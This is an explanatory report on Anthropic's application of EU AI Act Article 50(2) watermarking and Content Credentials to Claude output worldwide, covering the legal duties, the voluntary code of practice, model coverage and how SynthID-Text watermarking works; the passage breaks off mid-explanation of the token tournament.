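# Anthropic's decision to apply EU-mandated watermarking to Claude worldwide

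## What Anthropic announced and what it has put into effect

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that text from its new Claude models would carry an invisible watermark, a statistical pattern that a suitable tool can use to recognise the text as Claude's. The watermark is meant to comply with Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act, which requires companies that supply generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable way. Anthropic said it would apply the watermark worldwide, not only in the EU.

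### Watermarks, metadata and labels

Claude is a large language model, a program that continues a given text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model calculates how likely each possible next token is, and a random draw picks one of the likely candidates. Anthropic's method replaces the source of that randomness with a calculation that uses a secret key. This produces a text watermark, a pattern in the model's word choices that readers cannot see but that a detector with the key can find. Anthropic explained in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) that the method adds no hidden characters and that the pattern holds no information about the user or the conversation. Because the pattern is in the words themselves, it is carried over when somebody copies the text into an email or a web page.

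Anthropic uses a different mark for images and some other files that Claude makes. It attaches a small signed note, called a Content Credential, which records that Claude made or processed the file. The note goes in the file's metadata, the data stored alongside a digital photograph that usually includes the date and camera model, so the picture itself doesn't change.

Readers see neither the watermark nor the Content Credential. The Next Web, in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* (2026), stressed that a machine-readable mark is not a visible label, and that under the AI Act the duty to show people a label falls largely on deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their work. If a newspaper has Claude write an article and draw a chart for it, for example, the article's wording will contain the watermark and the chart's file will contain a Content Credential,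 but readers will see a notice about the use of AI only if the newspaper adds one.

### From the signature to the first watermarked text

In July 2026, Anthropic signed the EU's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, a voluntary code that sets out how a company can meet the duty in Article 50(2). That duty came into force on 2 August. About a week later, Anthropic listed what it would mark and where in a help-centre article, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. PPC Land, in *Claude text gains invisible watermarks across 5 Anthropic products* (2026), dated the article's update to 10 August, and Android Authority reported the plans the next day in *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text* (2026). The explanatory post followed on 14 August and answered questions from users.

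Anthropic signed the code in July, before the duty applied, according to its post of 14 August, in which it counted itself among around 190 signatories. Some readers have concluded that it signed in August, because Anthropic wrote in the help-centre article only that it "has signed" the code, without giving a date, and the press reported this as news in the second week of August. In August Anthropic announced its plan for carrying out the commitment, including applying it worldwide.

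A second mistake concerns the marking itself, and it matters more to anyone trying to identify watermarked texts. Ticong (2026) wrote in *Claude Now Leaves Machine-Readable Marks on AI-Generated Content* that the marking system "took effect August 2". The Next Web reported in its headline that Anthropic was already marking all of Claude's output, although its article explained that older models had yet to be updated. Axios correctly reported in *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) that the commitment applied to new models, meaning those launched on or after 2 August.

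No such models existed on 2 August. Anthropic's *Release notes* for its apps date the launch of Claude Opus 5 to 24 July, nine days before the cut-off. The next models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, launched on 1 September, and Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* for developers record that text from both carries the watermark. Digital Citizen's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 Add Invisible Watermarks* (2026) also identified them as the first models released after the cut-off. Anyone who used Claude in August, inside or outside the EU, was therefore almost certainly still getting text without a watermark. Anthropic's post of 14 August is consistent with this, since it begins by describing what "future Claude models" will do. *Provenance, Not Proof*, a commentary from the United Nations University, similarly complained at the time that the policy was narrower than the coverage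 suggested.

The delay for older models was lawful because the AI Act gives systems that were already on the market a transition period, which according to PPC Land ran until 2 December 2026. Anthropic said in August that it would add the watermark to its earlier models over the following months. At the end of October it e-mailed customers who use Claude through its API, the interface by which other companies' software calls the model. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude-Wasserzeichen nun für ältere Modelle*, reported that the e-mail announced watermarks for text from Mythos 5, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 from 3 November. Anthropic's developer notes for that day listed all of these except Opus 4.6. Anthropic seems to have postponed the watermark for that model, which still had none in the help centre's list a week later.

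### Models, products and cloud platforms

Haiku is the small, cheap line of Claude models, Sonnet and Opus are larger, and Fable is the most capable one available to the public. Only organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use the Mythos models. The table below shows the position at about 10 November. It combines launch dates with the table of eighteen models in the November version of Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

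| Claude models | Launched | Text watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | From launch |
| Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | 22 September to 7 October 2026 | From launch |
| Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | From launch |
| Opus 5, Sonnet 5, Fable 5, Opus 4.8 | 28 May to 24 July 2026 | Added after launch |
| Mythos 5, Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 | 17 February to 9 June 2026 | From 3 November 2026 |
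| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 to February 2026 | Not yet |

Fourteen of the eighteen models had the watermark by then, and seven of them dated from before 2 August. The notice of 3 November does not mention Opus 5, Sonnet 5, Fable 5 or Opus 4.8, so Anthropic presumably dealt with them earlier in the autumn. The four models in the last row each had one tick, apparently for Content Credentials. Sonnet 4.5 may never have needed more, because Anthropic had scheduled its removal from the API for 30 November, two days before the transition period ended.

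Anthropic applies the watermark at the level of the model, so text from a watermarked model carries the same pattern whether it comes from the Claude apps, the API, the programming tool Claude Code, the office agent Claude Cowork, or Claude Tag, which answers people inside the chat program Slack. The same is true when a business rents Claude through Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. The only delay was on Bedrock, Amazon's own service for renting AI models, where the three models of 3 November were due to have the watermark by 10 November.

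Customers cannot turn the watermark off on Anthropic's own platforms or on the cloud platforms, according to the October e-mail cited by Cornelißen. However, developers who call Sonnet 4.6 may get text without a reliable watermark if they change temperature, top_p or top_k from its default. These settings govern how freely the model picks among likely tokens. The e-mail gave the same warning for Opus 4.6. From Opus 4.7 onwards, the API rejects requests that change these settings. Cornelißen takes this to be how Anthropic solved the problem, but Opus 4.7 came out in April, three months before Anthropic signed the code, so the company may have had other reasons.

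### What a Content Credential records

Content Credentials are an open standard that long predates Anthropic's use of it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, maintains the specification, and its adopters include camera makers, Adobe and the BBC. According to Google Cloud's *Content Credentials*, a credential can record how a file was created, which tools were used on it and what edits were made. For AI-made files, C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026) also describes entries that declare the use of AI, identify which region of an image or stretch of a recording an AI altered, and preserve the prompt and reference material behind the result.

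According to Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude*, the page for its free checking tool, a Claude credential indicates that Claude may have made or processed the file. It doesn't identify the author or the user.

Anthropic signs the note cryptographically, so anyone with software that reads the standard can confirm that it came from Anthropic and check whether anyone has since tampered with it. The signature doesn't prevent removal, because the note is metadata stored alongside the content. Anthropic says the metadata can be lost when someone converts the file to another format, re-saves it, or takes a screenshot, so people can remove it without meaning to. A valid note is therefore good evidence about the file it comes with, but a missing one doesn't show that the file came from somewhere other than Claude.

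A text watermark survives reformatting, but heavy rewriting or translation by someone else can weaken or erase it. A very short passage may also contain too few word choices for a detector to detect the watermark.

Files are also covered less consistently than text. Anthropic's examples of supported types are the image formats PNG, JPEG and SVG. The developer notes for 1 September add video and audio, for files that Claude makes by running code and the developer downloads through Anthropic's file service. Anthropic can only attach a credential where Claude creates a file, so credentials, unlike the watermark, depend on the platform. Anthropic's November list says they are available in the Claude apps and on the API, including the versions Anthropic offers through AWS and Microsoft Foundry. Bedrock and Google Cloud are not on that list, so a company using Claude there gets watermarked text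 but may not get credentials in its files.

### Who can check

Anthropic promised that detection would follow marking. In mid-August no detection tool existed, and Anthropic said only that it would soon offer one for text. By the time Fable 5.1 came out at the start of September, a detection service was open to selected organisations, according to Digital Citizen. In November Anthropic still described it as a private preview.

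According to Anthropic, regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and civil society groups in the EU can apply for access to the text detector. Businesses can also apply if they need to check their own Claude output to meet their duties under the Act. Everyone else can use only the file checker, which runs in the browser, leaves the file on the user's device and does not check text. A teacher with a suspicious essay would have to go through a school or university with access to the text detector, and a private person with a suspicious e-mail cannot use the detector for now. Anthropic says it plans to widen access over time.

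## What Article 50(2) requires, and of whom

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, dates from 2024 and has come into force in stages. Article 50 deals with transparency, and Anthropic's watermark is meant to meet the duty in its second paragraph. Companies that supply AI systems for generating audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. Their techniques must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible.

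Those words leave a lot open to interpretation. The most detailed reading of them is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The Commission, the EU's executive, approved their content on 20 July, 13 days before the duty began to apply. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The European Commission (2026) explained in its covering communication that they would not apply until it had formally adopted them in all the EU's languages. By 5 November it had posted 23 language versions on its download page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (European Commission, 2026), and stated there that it had adopted them.

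### Who has to mark

The duty falls on the provider. The Act defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has somebody else develop it, and places it on the EU market or puts it into service there under its own name or trademark. This applies whether or not the provider charges for the system, and wherever it is based. Anthropic is the provider of the Claude apps.

An AI system in this sense is a finished product, such as a chatbot, and Article 50 doesn't expressly cover the model inside it. But the Commission allows a company that makes both to do the marking in the model, as Anthropic does. It also allows providers to rely on a mark that another company's model adds. If a French software firm builds a drafting tool for lawyers on Claude and sells it under its own brand, the firm is the tool's provider. It can rely on Anthropic's watermark, but if a regulator asks, the firm has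 to show that the tool's output meets the standard.

Providers that release a system under an open-source licence have the same duty, as do providers whose customers use the system only for personal purposes. The Act exempts those customers from the duties of deployers, but this exemption doesn't cover the provider. In the Commission's example, the provider of an image generator has to mark a deepfake that someone makes for a family Christmas card.

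### Which outputs count

Article 50(2) covers only audio, image, video and text, but the Commission reads each category broadly. It treats text as any sequence of characters or numbers that people can read and understand, including text that a person and an AI wrote together.

The rule aims to let people tell AI-made content from other content, so the Commission exempts output that no person needs to read. This includes messages that AI agents send only to each other, the reasoning a model works through before it answers, and source code and its comments. A program that Claude Code writes does not need a mark under the Act, but a report describing that program to a customer does. Single words, image captions and other very short outputs are also exempt.

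A further, narrow exception covers some business uses. The output must be strictly technical, seen only by a limited, pre-defined group of professionals inside the organisations concerned, and not meant for anyone outside. The exception could cover a factory's internal maintenance instructions, but not a system open to the public, such as the Claude apps.

### Marked and detectable

A mark is machine-readable if software can find, recognise and extract it without human help. Providers can choose the technique, and the Commission accepts one or several if the result meets the standard. The Act's preamble gives watermarks, metadata, cryptographic proofs of origin, logs and fingerprints as examples. Providers don't have to record a file's whole history. Data-protection law limits what they may put in the mark, and the Commission advises against processing information about the content's creator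 for this purpose. Anthropic's watermark fits that advice because it holds no information about the user.

The Act requires providers to make a means of detection available as well as to mark content. The Commission interprets this as available to "the persons potentially exposed to the content", with a result that a human can read. Anthropic's text detector, which ordinary readers still couldn't use in November, doesn't seem to meet that standard. However, when supervising companies that have signed the transparency code, the Commission and national authorities will focus on whether they follow it. Anthropic's position therefore depends largely on what the code says about access to detectors.

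### How good the technique has to be

The four qualities overlap somewhat. In the Commission's reading, a reliable technique accurately separates the provider's AI output from other content under ordinary conditions, and a robust one still does so after common alterations or a deliberate attack. An effective technique lets the provider detect its own marks, which helps people recognise the content as artificial. Interoperability means that marking and detection should work across different providers' systems, so that a reader can check a text without knowing whose model wrote it.

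Two of these requirements, robustness and interoperability, are hard to meet for text. Heavy rewriting can erase a text watermark. For interoperability, the Commission wants public, industry-standard detection tools that any third party can build into its own software and ideally run on its own device. But nobody can run a detector for Claude's watermark without Anthropic's secret key. No common standard for watermark detection exists yet, so the Commission accepts a provider's own detector for now, as long as it works with other providers' detectors.

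Because the duty applies only as far as is "technically feasible", providers don't have to use a technique that nobody has developed yet or that isn't on the market. Authorities measure them against the "state of the art", which means accepted good practice and may lag behind the latest research. Feasibility is an objective test, so a company can't escape the duty because it lacks the engineers. Cost counts only in that a technique may be too expensive for the small benefit it would bring the public. Providers must also keep up as the technology improves, so a watermark that is good enough in 2026 may not be good enough later.

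### The exemption for editing

Article 50(2) has three exceptions. The duty doesn't apply to systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime. It also doesn't apply to the extent that a system performs an assistive function for standard editing, or doesn't substantially alter the input or its meaning. These last two exceptions matter to anyone who uses a chatbot to tidy up their writing.

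The Commission takes standard editing to mean preparing existing content for publication, for example by making small improvements to grammar, readability or format. Editing is no longer standard once it materially changes the content in a way that affects meaning, style or intent. The table lists some of the Commission's examples.

| Content | Exempt | Not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Spelling and grammar correction, minor stylistic polishing, translation, transcription of a conversation | Summaries; paraphrases and rewriting that change style, structure and meaning |
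| Images | Minor cropping, red-eye removal, blurring of faces, colouring a black-and-white picture | Replacing a face; altering body shape or skin colour; adding or removing people so that the meaning changes |
| Audio and video | Noise reduction, limited stabilisation, small changes of playback speed | Realistic speech in a particular person's voice; realistic video of events that never happened |

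The model chooses nearly every word of a translation, much as it does in a summary, but the Commission exempts the translation, presumably because the meaning stays the same.

For a general chatbot, the exemption applies to each output separately. If a user asks Claude to correct the commas in a letter of complaint, the resulting text is exempt. If the user then asks for a friendlier letter, Claude has to change the style and perhaps the intent, so the duty to mark applies. To use the exemption fully, a provider would have to sort such requests one by one. The provider may also mark exempt text, which matters to people whose own prose Claude has only proofread.

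### The deployer's duty to label

Article 50(4) applies to deployers, such as a newspaper that uses Claude, and covers far less content. According to the European Commission's FAQ, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, deployers must label deepfakes, meaning AI-made or altered images, recordings and videos that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. They must also label AI-generated or manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, public health or consumer safety.

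Such a text needs no label if it has gone through human review or editorial control and somebody holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The reviewer has to examine the substance, so a spell-check is not enough. Under the Commission's guidelines, a self-published, AI-written book on climate change needs a label if nobody competent has read it, but a newspaper article that the editor-in-chief has checked does not. A newspaper therefore doesn't have to tell readers that Claude drafted an article if an editor has properly checked it. Anthropic must mark the text whether or not an editor checks it.

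People must be able to see or hear a deployer's label without any special tool, so a deployer can't rely on the provider's invisible mark. For evidently artistic or satirical deepfakes, a discreet notice that doesn't spoil the work is enough. Social networks and broadcasters that only pass on other people's AI content are not deployers and have no duty under Article 50, although the Commission encourages them to leave the marks intact.

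### Where the Act applies

Article 2 sets the Act's territorial reach, and two of its rules matter to Anthropic. The first applies the Act to providers that place AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows this rule unchanged. The second applies the Act to providers outside the EU when "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 2*).

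Lawyers noticed early that this second rule could reach very far. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope, part 2* (2024) compared it with the Act's preamble, which has the narrower phrase "intended to be used" in the EU. Under the article's wording, an American company with no European business might come under the Act because a stranger forwarded one of its texts to Paris. The Commission has since taken the narrower view that incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use should not by itself bring a foreign provider under the Act if it doesn't offer its system in the EU. Anthropic can't rely on that view directly, because it offers Claude there.

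On the better reading of the Act, Anthropic's worldwide watermark goes further than the law requires. Nothing in Article 2, Article 50 or the guidelines expressly requires a provider to mark output that people make and use outside the EU. The Act regulates the supply and use of AI in the EU, and the Commission ties the provider's duty to the system as placed on that market. It is hard to apply that duty to a subscription that Anthropic sells to somebody in Chicago. A lawyer could still argue that the duty covers all of Claude's output, because Claude is on the EU market and Article 50(2) refers to the system's outputs without adding "in the Union".

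### Fines, enforcement and the transition period

A company that breaches Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher for companies with a turnover above €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, the limit is the lower of the two amounts.

National market surveillance authorities, which police EU product rules, enforce most of Article 50. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, makes Claude an exception. It gives the Commission's AI Office sole charge of most systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model inside them. The AI Office therefore supervises Anthropic's own apps, while a national authority would normally supervise the French firm's drafting tool.

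The AI Office can start an investigation itself or act on a complaint, which anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can file. It can demand information and inspect a company's premises in the EU. Before finding that a company has broken the rules, it must send the company its preliminary findings. The company can then offer commitments, which the Office may make binding. If a company ignores a decision, the Office can impose a further penalty for each day of delay, up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover.

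The same amending law created the transition period by adding Article 111(4) to the Act. Providers of generative systems that had been on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply with Article 50(2), whose wording did not change. The European Union said providers needed time to adapt without disrupting the market. The amending law dates from 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before Article 50 began to apply.

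The four extra months applied only to the marking and detection requirements. Deployers had to label deepfakes from 2 August, and chatbots had to identify themselves as AI from the same day unless this was obvious. Content from before 2 August does not need to be marked.

Anthropic treats each model as a separate system. Under this approach, the older models that still lacked a watermark in November needed one by 2 December for the company to keep offering them in the EU.

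### One report in three places

Suppose a consulting firm asks one of the new Claude models for a 20-page report on battery prices. The report is new text and goes well beyond editing, so Article 50(2) covers it. The firm has no duty to label the report in any of the three cases below, because the firm sends it privately to one client instead of publishing it.

In the first case, the consultant works in Berlin. Anthropic has placed Claude on the EU market and a customer there is using it, so Anthropic must mark the report, regardless of where it has its headquarters.

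If the consultant and the reader were both in Chicago instead, Claude and the report would both be used in the United States, so the rule about output used in the EU wouldn't apply. Anthropic would have to mark the report only if the broad argument from the wording of Article 50(2) were right, and neither the Act nor the guidelines clearly support that argument.

In the third case the consultant is still in Chicago, but the client is in Berlin. The output is used in the EU, and on the wording of Article 2 this is enough to oblige Anthropic to mark it. Recital 22, in the Act's preamble, describes a similar situation in which a European company hires a foreign one, which runs an AI system abroad and sends back the output. That example concerns a "high-risk" system, which faces stricter rules, but the same reasoning applies here.

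The preamble's phrase "intended to be used" leaves some doubt about this last case. The consultant intends the report for Berlin, but Anthropic has the duty to mark it and may not know where it is going, because the two consultants in Chicago could type the same request.

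## What the voluntary code adds and why Anthropic signed it

Article 50(2) lets providers choose how to mark AI-generated text. The transparency code leaves signatories little of that choice, because it requires an invisible watermark in ordinary text of more than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. Anthropic's decision to watermark Claude's text therefore follows more directly from the code than from the Act.

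### How the code came about

Under the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office must encourage codes of practice on marking and labelling. The process began on 4 September 2025, when the Office called for participants, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board adopted Code of Practice*. The Office appointed six independent experts to lead the drafting. Kalina Bontcheva chaired the group on providers and Anja Bechmann the group on deployers. More than 187 participants from companies, universities, civil society, rights holders and national governments took part, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

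Drafts of the code came out in December 2025 and March 2026. The European Commission described the second as simpler and more flexible than the first, after comments from companies, member states and members of the European Parliament. The final text, the Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), appeared on 10 June, 53 days before the duty to mark began to apply.

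Section 1 of the code covers marking and detection by providers, and Section 2 covers visible labelling by deployers. Deployers who sign Section 2 agree to put an icon built around the letters "AI" on deepfakes and on public-interest text that no editor has reviewed. For sound recordings, they can use a short spoken notice. According to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*, an organisation can sign either section or both, but must accept every commitment in a section it signs. Anthropic signed only Section 1.

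Under the code, measures that signatories "will" take are mandatory and monitored by authorities, while those they are "encouraged" to take or "may" take are optional. The mandatory measures are much more specific than Article 50(2), so a company that signs gives up some room to argue about what the Act means. The Commission maintains, however, that the code adds no obligations to those in the Act.

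### What signatories have to mark, and how

The experts concluded that no single technique yet meets all four of the Act's standards for most kinds of content. Signatories therefore have to combine digitally signed metadata, such as a Content Credential, with an imperceptible watermark in the content itself. Free-form text, such as a chatbot's answer on the screen, cannot carry metadata, so a watermark alone satisfies the code.

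| Output | Signed metadata | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Images, audio and video | Required | Required |
| Text in a file, such as a PDF or Word document | Required | Required unless very short |
| Free-form text of more than 200 tokens | Not possible | Required |
| Free-form text of fewer than 200 tokens | Not possible | Not required |

The boundary between the two kinds of text isn't always clear. The code's glossary counts an HTML file as a container that can hold metadata, but counts the text shown on a website as free-form.

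The experts set the limit at 200 tokens because current techniques can mark a text of that length with at least basic reliability, and they expect the limit to fall as techniques improve. For texts near the limit, according to the code, "watermarking still needs to be applied, even though it may have lower reliability".

A provider could instead keep a copy of everything its model writes and compare suspicious texts with the copies. The code allows such logging only as a supplement to the techniques it prescribes, and under strict privacy conditions. A signatory can replace those techniques only if it proves to the authorities that its own technique performs at least as well. Anthropic's main product is text, so signing Section 1 meant watermarking unless it could prove that an alternative worked at least as well.

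Anthropic's treatment of images is harder to reconcile with the code. The code requires both layers for images, but in its help-centre article Anthropic describes a Content Credential for files such as PNGs and JPEGs and no watermark in the picture. Anthropic may think a chart drawn by a program Claude wrote falls outside this rule, but it doesn't explain this in the article.

Signatories also have to protect metadata. If a user uploads a photograph with a Content Credential, the provider's system must keep the existing marks as far as it can. The provider must also forbid customers, in its terms of use or documentation, from deliberately removing or tampering with metadata marks. The required ban doesn't cover watermarks, so rewriting Claude's text to weaken its watermark would not break any term the code prescribes, although Anthropic could adopt a wider ban. Signatories must not sell or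 advertise tools for getting around metadata marks or watermarks.

### Detectors

Signatories must generally offer a free detector to everyone who may come across their AI's output. Detectors for watermarks in free-form text may give misleading results, so the code lets signatories restrict them to verified experts with a legitimate need, such as regulators and fact-checkers. These experts must get free access with no limit on the number of requests.

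This exception largely settles whether Anthropic may keep its text detector in a private preview, because the groups Anthropic admits closely match the code's list. The exception must end when more reliable text detectors become the state of the art, though the experts set no date for this.

The code also sets rules for running a detector. The provider may use submitted texts only for the check, with narrow exceptions such as security, and must delete them immediately afterwards. Where possible, it must tell the user whether the result is based on metadata, a watermark or something else. On request, it must supply the result as a signed file, which a journalist could keep as evidence. A provider that replaces its detector must ensure the new one still recognises older marked content.

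A reader who suspects that an AI wrote a text usually doesn't know which company's detector to try. Signatories must have a solution to this problem by 2 February 2027. They can adopt a common method for querying one another's detectors, build a joint detector, add a "signpost" (an openly readable mark that indicates which detector to use), or choose another solution that works comparably well.

### Testing

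Signatories have to test their marks and detectors before they release a system and regularly afterwards. They measure error rates on their own marked output and on other content, using texts of different lengths and kinds. They also have to check how well the marks survive ordinary changes and deliberate attacks. For text, the listed changes include paraphrasing, swapping words, translating into another language and back, and replacing letters with lookalikes from another alphabet.

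The code sets no maximum error rate. Tech Policy Press' *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice Explained* pointed out that the code came before any widely accepted benchmarks, so providers will at first rely on their own tests. They have to keep documentation and give it to the authorities on a reasoned request, but the code doesn't expressly require them to publish the results. GeekWire complained in August that Anthropic had released no false positive rate, the share of unmarked texts that its detector would wrongly report as watermarked. Anthropic could withhold that figure from the public and still meet its testing commitment.

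### What a signature is worth

A code of this kind has little legal value until the EU's institutions assess it. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* reports that the Commission found the code adequate on 8 July 2026 and that the AI Board, which represents the member states, did so the next day. Companies that signed before then did so on condition that both assessments were positive.

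Since then, signatories anywhere in the EU have been able to rely on the code to demonstrate that they comply with Article 50(2). However, the official conclusion, which Reed Smith quotes, is that following the code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The law firm Faegre Drinker also wrote in *EU AI Act* (2026) that signing is "not" a "safe harbour". Authorities can still investigate a signatory and find its watermark inadequate.

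The main benefit of signing is that a regulator would begin by checking whether Anthropic had carried out the code's measures, rather than having to work out from first principles what a "robust" text watermark is. The European Commission's *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) says that enforcement for signatories "will be focused on monitoring adherence to the code". Signing might also reduce any fine, because the Commission's guidelines allow authorities to count measures taken under the code as a mitigating factor, according to William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published*.

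A company that doesn't sign the code has the same legal duty to mark text as one that does. It may be able to defend a technique other than watermarking, but it has to show that its methods are adequate. The European Commission warns that such a company may have to compare its methods with the code's measures one by one and answer more requests for information. The Commission also says that different national authorities will assess non-signatories individually.

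Recognition in every member state matters more to the firms that build products on Claude than to Anthropic, because national authorities usually oversee those firms, while only the AI Office oversees Anthropic's own apps.

Signatories can leave the code by sending the AI Office a letter from a senior executive. A company that leaves loses the benefits of signing but still has the same duty under the Act.

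### How many companies agreed to mark their output

About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, according to both the European Commission's list of signatories and Anthropic's August post. That total covers both sections of the code. GeekWire reported in August that only 82 of them had signed the section on marking.

The official list doesn't confirm the figure of 82, because the Commission updates the list and doesn't break down the July total. On 18 November it showed 103 signatories for Section 1 and 219 for Section 2. These were 266 different organisations, 56 of which had signed both sections. A count of 82 three months earlier is consistent with these numbers.

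If GeekWire's count is right, more than half of the July signatories had agreed only to the rules on labels. Readers could therefore easily misread the statement in Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text* that roughly 190 companies had committed to the framework behind Anthropic's duty as a provider. Even the signatories of Section 1 are not all companies with large language models. They include Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but also Lufthansa, the provincial council of Barcelona and several small firms that sell detection tools.

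### Signing for the model as well as the apps

Anthropic signed Section 1 both as a provider of AI systems, which are finished products such as the Claude apps, and as a provider of AI models, which other companies build into their own products. The code allows model developers to join voluntarily to help those companies comply. When they do, the commitments in Section 1 apply to the model too, "as appropriate".

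The French software firm with the drafting tool for lawyers can therefore rely on Anthropic's detector as well as its watermark. It can also cite Anthropic's test results and documentation to a regulator instead of producing all of its own. The code encourages, but does not require, model developers to have a detector ready before a model goes on the market.

However, the firm can't assume that every Claude model will always leave a usable mark. By early December, Anthropic's help-centre list showed a text watermark for every model on it, including those that had lacked one a month before. But Anthropic's warning about changing temperature, top_p or top_k now covered six older models, among them Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. A firm that uses one of these models with its own settings would need to test the output itself. Anthropic tells its business customers to work out for themselves what Article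 50 requires of them.

Neither role obliged Anthropic to mark text outside Europe. The marking commitment covers the output of systems that a signatory places on the market or puts into service in the EU, and nothing else in Section 1 extends it further.

### Why Anthropic signed

In its post of 14 August, Anthropic wrote that it was introducing the watermark "to comply with the EU AI Act", and in its help-centre article it mentioned both its legal obligations and a wish to support transparency. Anthropic disclosed the change by updating a help page, without a product announcement, and Barnes & Thornburg took this as a fair signal that the company was complying with a rule rather than launching a feature. The longer post a few days later weakens that argument a little, but Anthropic gave the same reason there.

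This explains the watermark better than it explains the signature. Anthropic would have had to mark Claude's output in the EU even without signing the code, so it must have seen some advantage in signing. It didn't say in August what the advantage was, and the other explanations are inferences.

Legal certainty is the most obvious motive for signing. The Commission advertised it to every potential signatory, and it was particularly useful to Anthropic because the Act's standards are hardest to meet for text. The code allows a single layer of marking for text, lower reliability and a restricted detector. A company that hadn't signed could argue for the same concessions, but it would have to make the case itself. The evidence for this motive is circumstantial, since it consists of what Anthropic stood to gain.

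There is better evidence that Anthropic had its business customers in mind. It chose to sign as a model provider, an option whose stated purpose in the code is to help downstream companies. Anthropic also tells customers that it aims to help them meet their own transparency obligations, and it gives selected businesses access to its detector for this purpose. If Claude's text weren't already marked, each customer with a product covered by Article 50(2) would have to mark it another way. But Anthropic hasn't said that customer demand led it to sign.

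Anthropic's record with EU codes supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. In 2025 it signed the code of practice for general-purpose AI models, a separate document that deals with other parts of the Act. When it announced its intention to sign, Anthropic praised the code's flexible safety standards and promised to work with the AI Office. But a company's decision on one code is a poor guide to its decision on the other. Meta refused to sign the 2025 code, as PYMNTS reported at the time, and then signed Section 1 of the transparency code a year later.

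Anthropic's public support for transparency rules is the weakest of these explanations. In the 2025 statement, Anthropic called for rules requiring AI developers to document how they identify, assess and reduce risks, especially catastrophic ones such as help with biological or nuclear weapons. It didn't mention marking a chatbot's text, which is a different kind of transparency. In 2024 Google DeepMind published the technique that Claude's watermark is based on, yet Anthropic released no model with a text watermark until September 2026, a month after the legal duty began.

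## How the watermark is written into text and detected

Anthropic says that Claude uses "a version of" SynthID-Text, a watermarking method that Google has used in its Gemini chatbot since 2024. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) describes the method. Anthropic traces the underlying idea to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. It hasn't published its settings, so Claude's watermark may differ in some details from the one in the paper.

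### From Aaronson's proposal to SynthID-Text

As Aaronson recounted in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, he worked out his scheme at OpenAI in autumn 2022, and his colleague Hendrik Kirchner built and tested it. OpenAI's leaders decided not to use it, mainly because they feared customers would dislike it and move to a competitor. Aaronson never published a paper about the scheme, but he gave many talks on it, including one at Anthropic.

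The random numbers used to choose among likely tokens usually come from a pseudorandom number generator, which turns a starting value, the seed, into numbers that look random to anyone who doesn't know the seed. Aaronson proposed calculating these numbers from a secret key and the preceding text, so that someone with the key can recalculate them later and check whether the words fit them.

Anthropic compares watermarking to a board game in which players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The moves are just as unpredictable to the players, but someone who knows the digits can work out afterwards that the moves probably came from pi.

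*Claude now watermarks its text*, an explainer on the research blog Blopig, describes the rule that Aaronson used. The software gives each possible token a pseudorandom number *u* between 0 and 1 and raises *u* to the power 1/*p*, where *p* is the model's probability for that token. It then writes the token with the highest result. This rule selects each token with probability exactly *p*, as an ordinary random draw would. But the selected tokens tend to have high values of *u*, which a detector with the key can measure by adding up −ln(1 − *u*) for every token. The sum averages about 1 per token in unmarked text and more in marked text.

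SynthID-Text also calculates its random numbers from a key and the preceding tokens, but selects each token through a small knockout tournament. Dathathri and colleagues compared the two rules on small open models from Google and Mistral. For texts of the same length, the tournament's watermark was easier to detect, especially where the model had few likely words to choose from.

### How a token wins the tournament

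Suppose that Claude has written "The weather today was cold and", which is Anthropic's example, and needs the next token. SynthID-Text proceeds as follows.

1. The software combines the secret key with the last few tokens (four in DeepMind's experiments) and scrambles them into a number, the seed.
2. From the seed, it calculates a score of 0 or 1 for each token in the model's vocabulary, as if it tossed a coin for each one. It calculates a fresh set of scores for every round.
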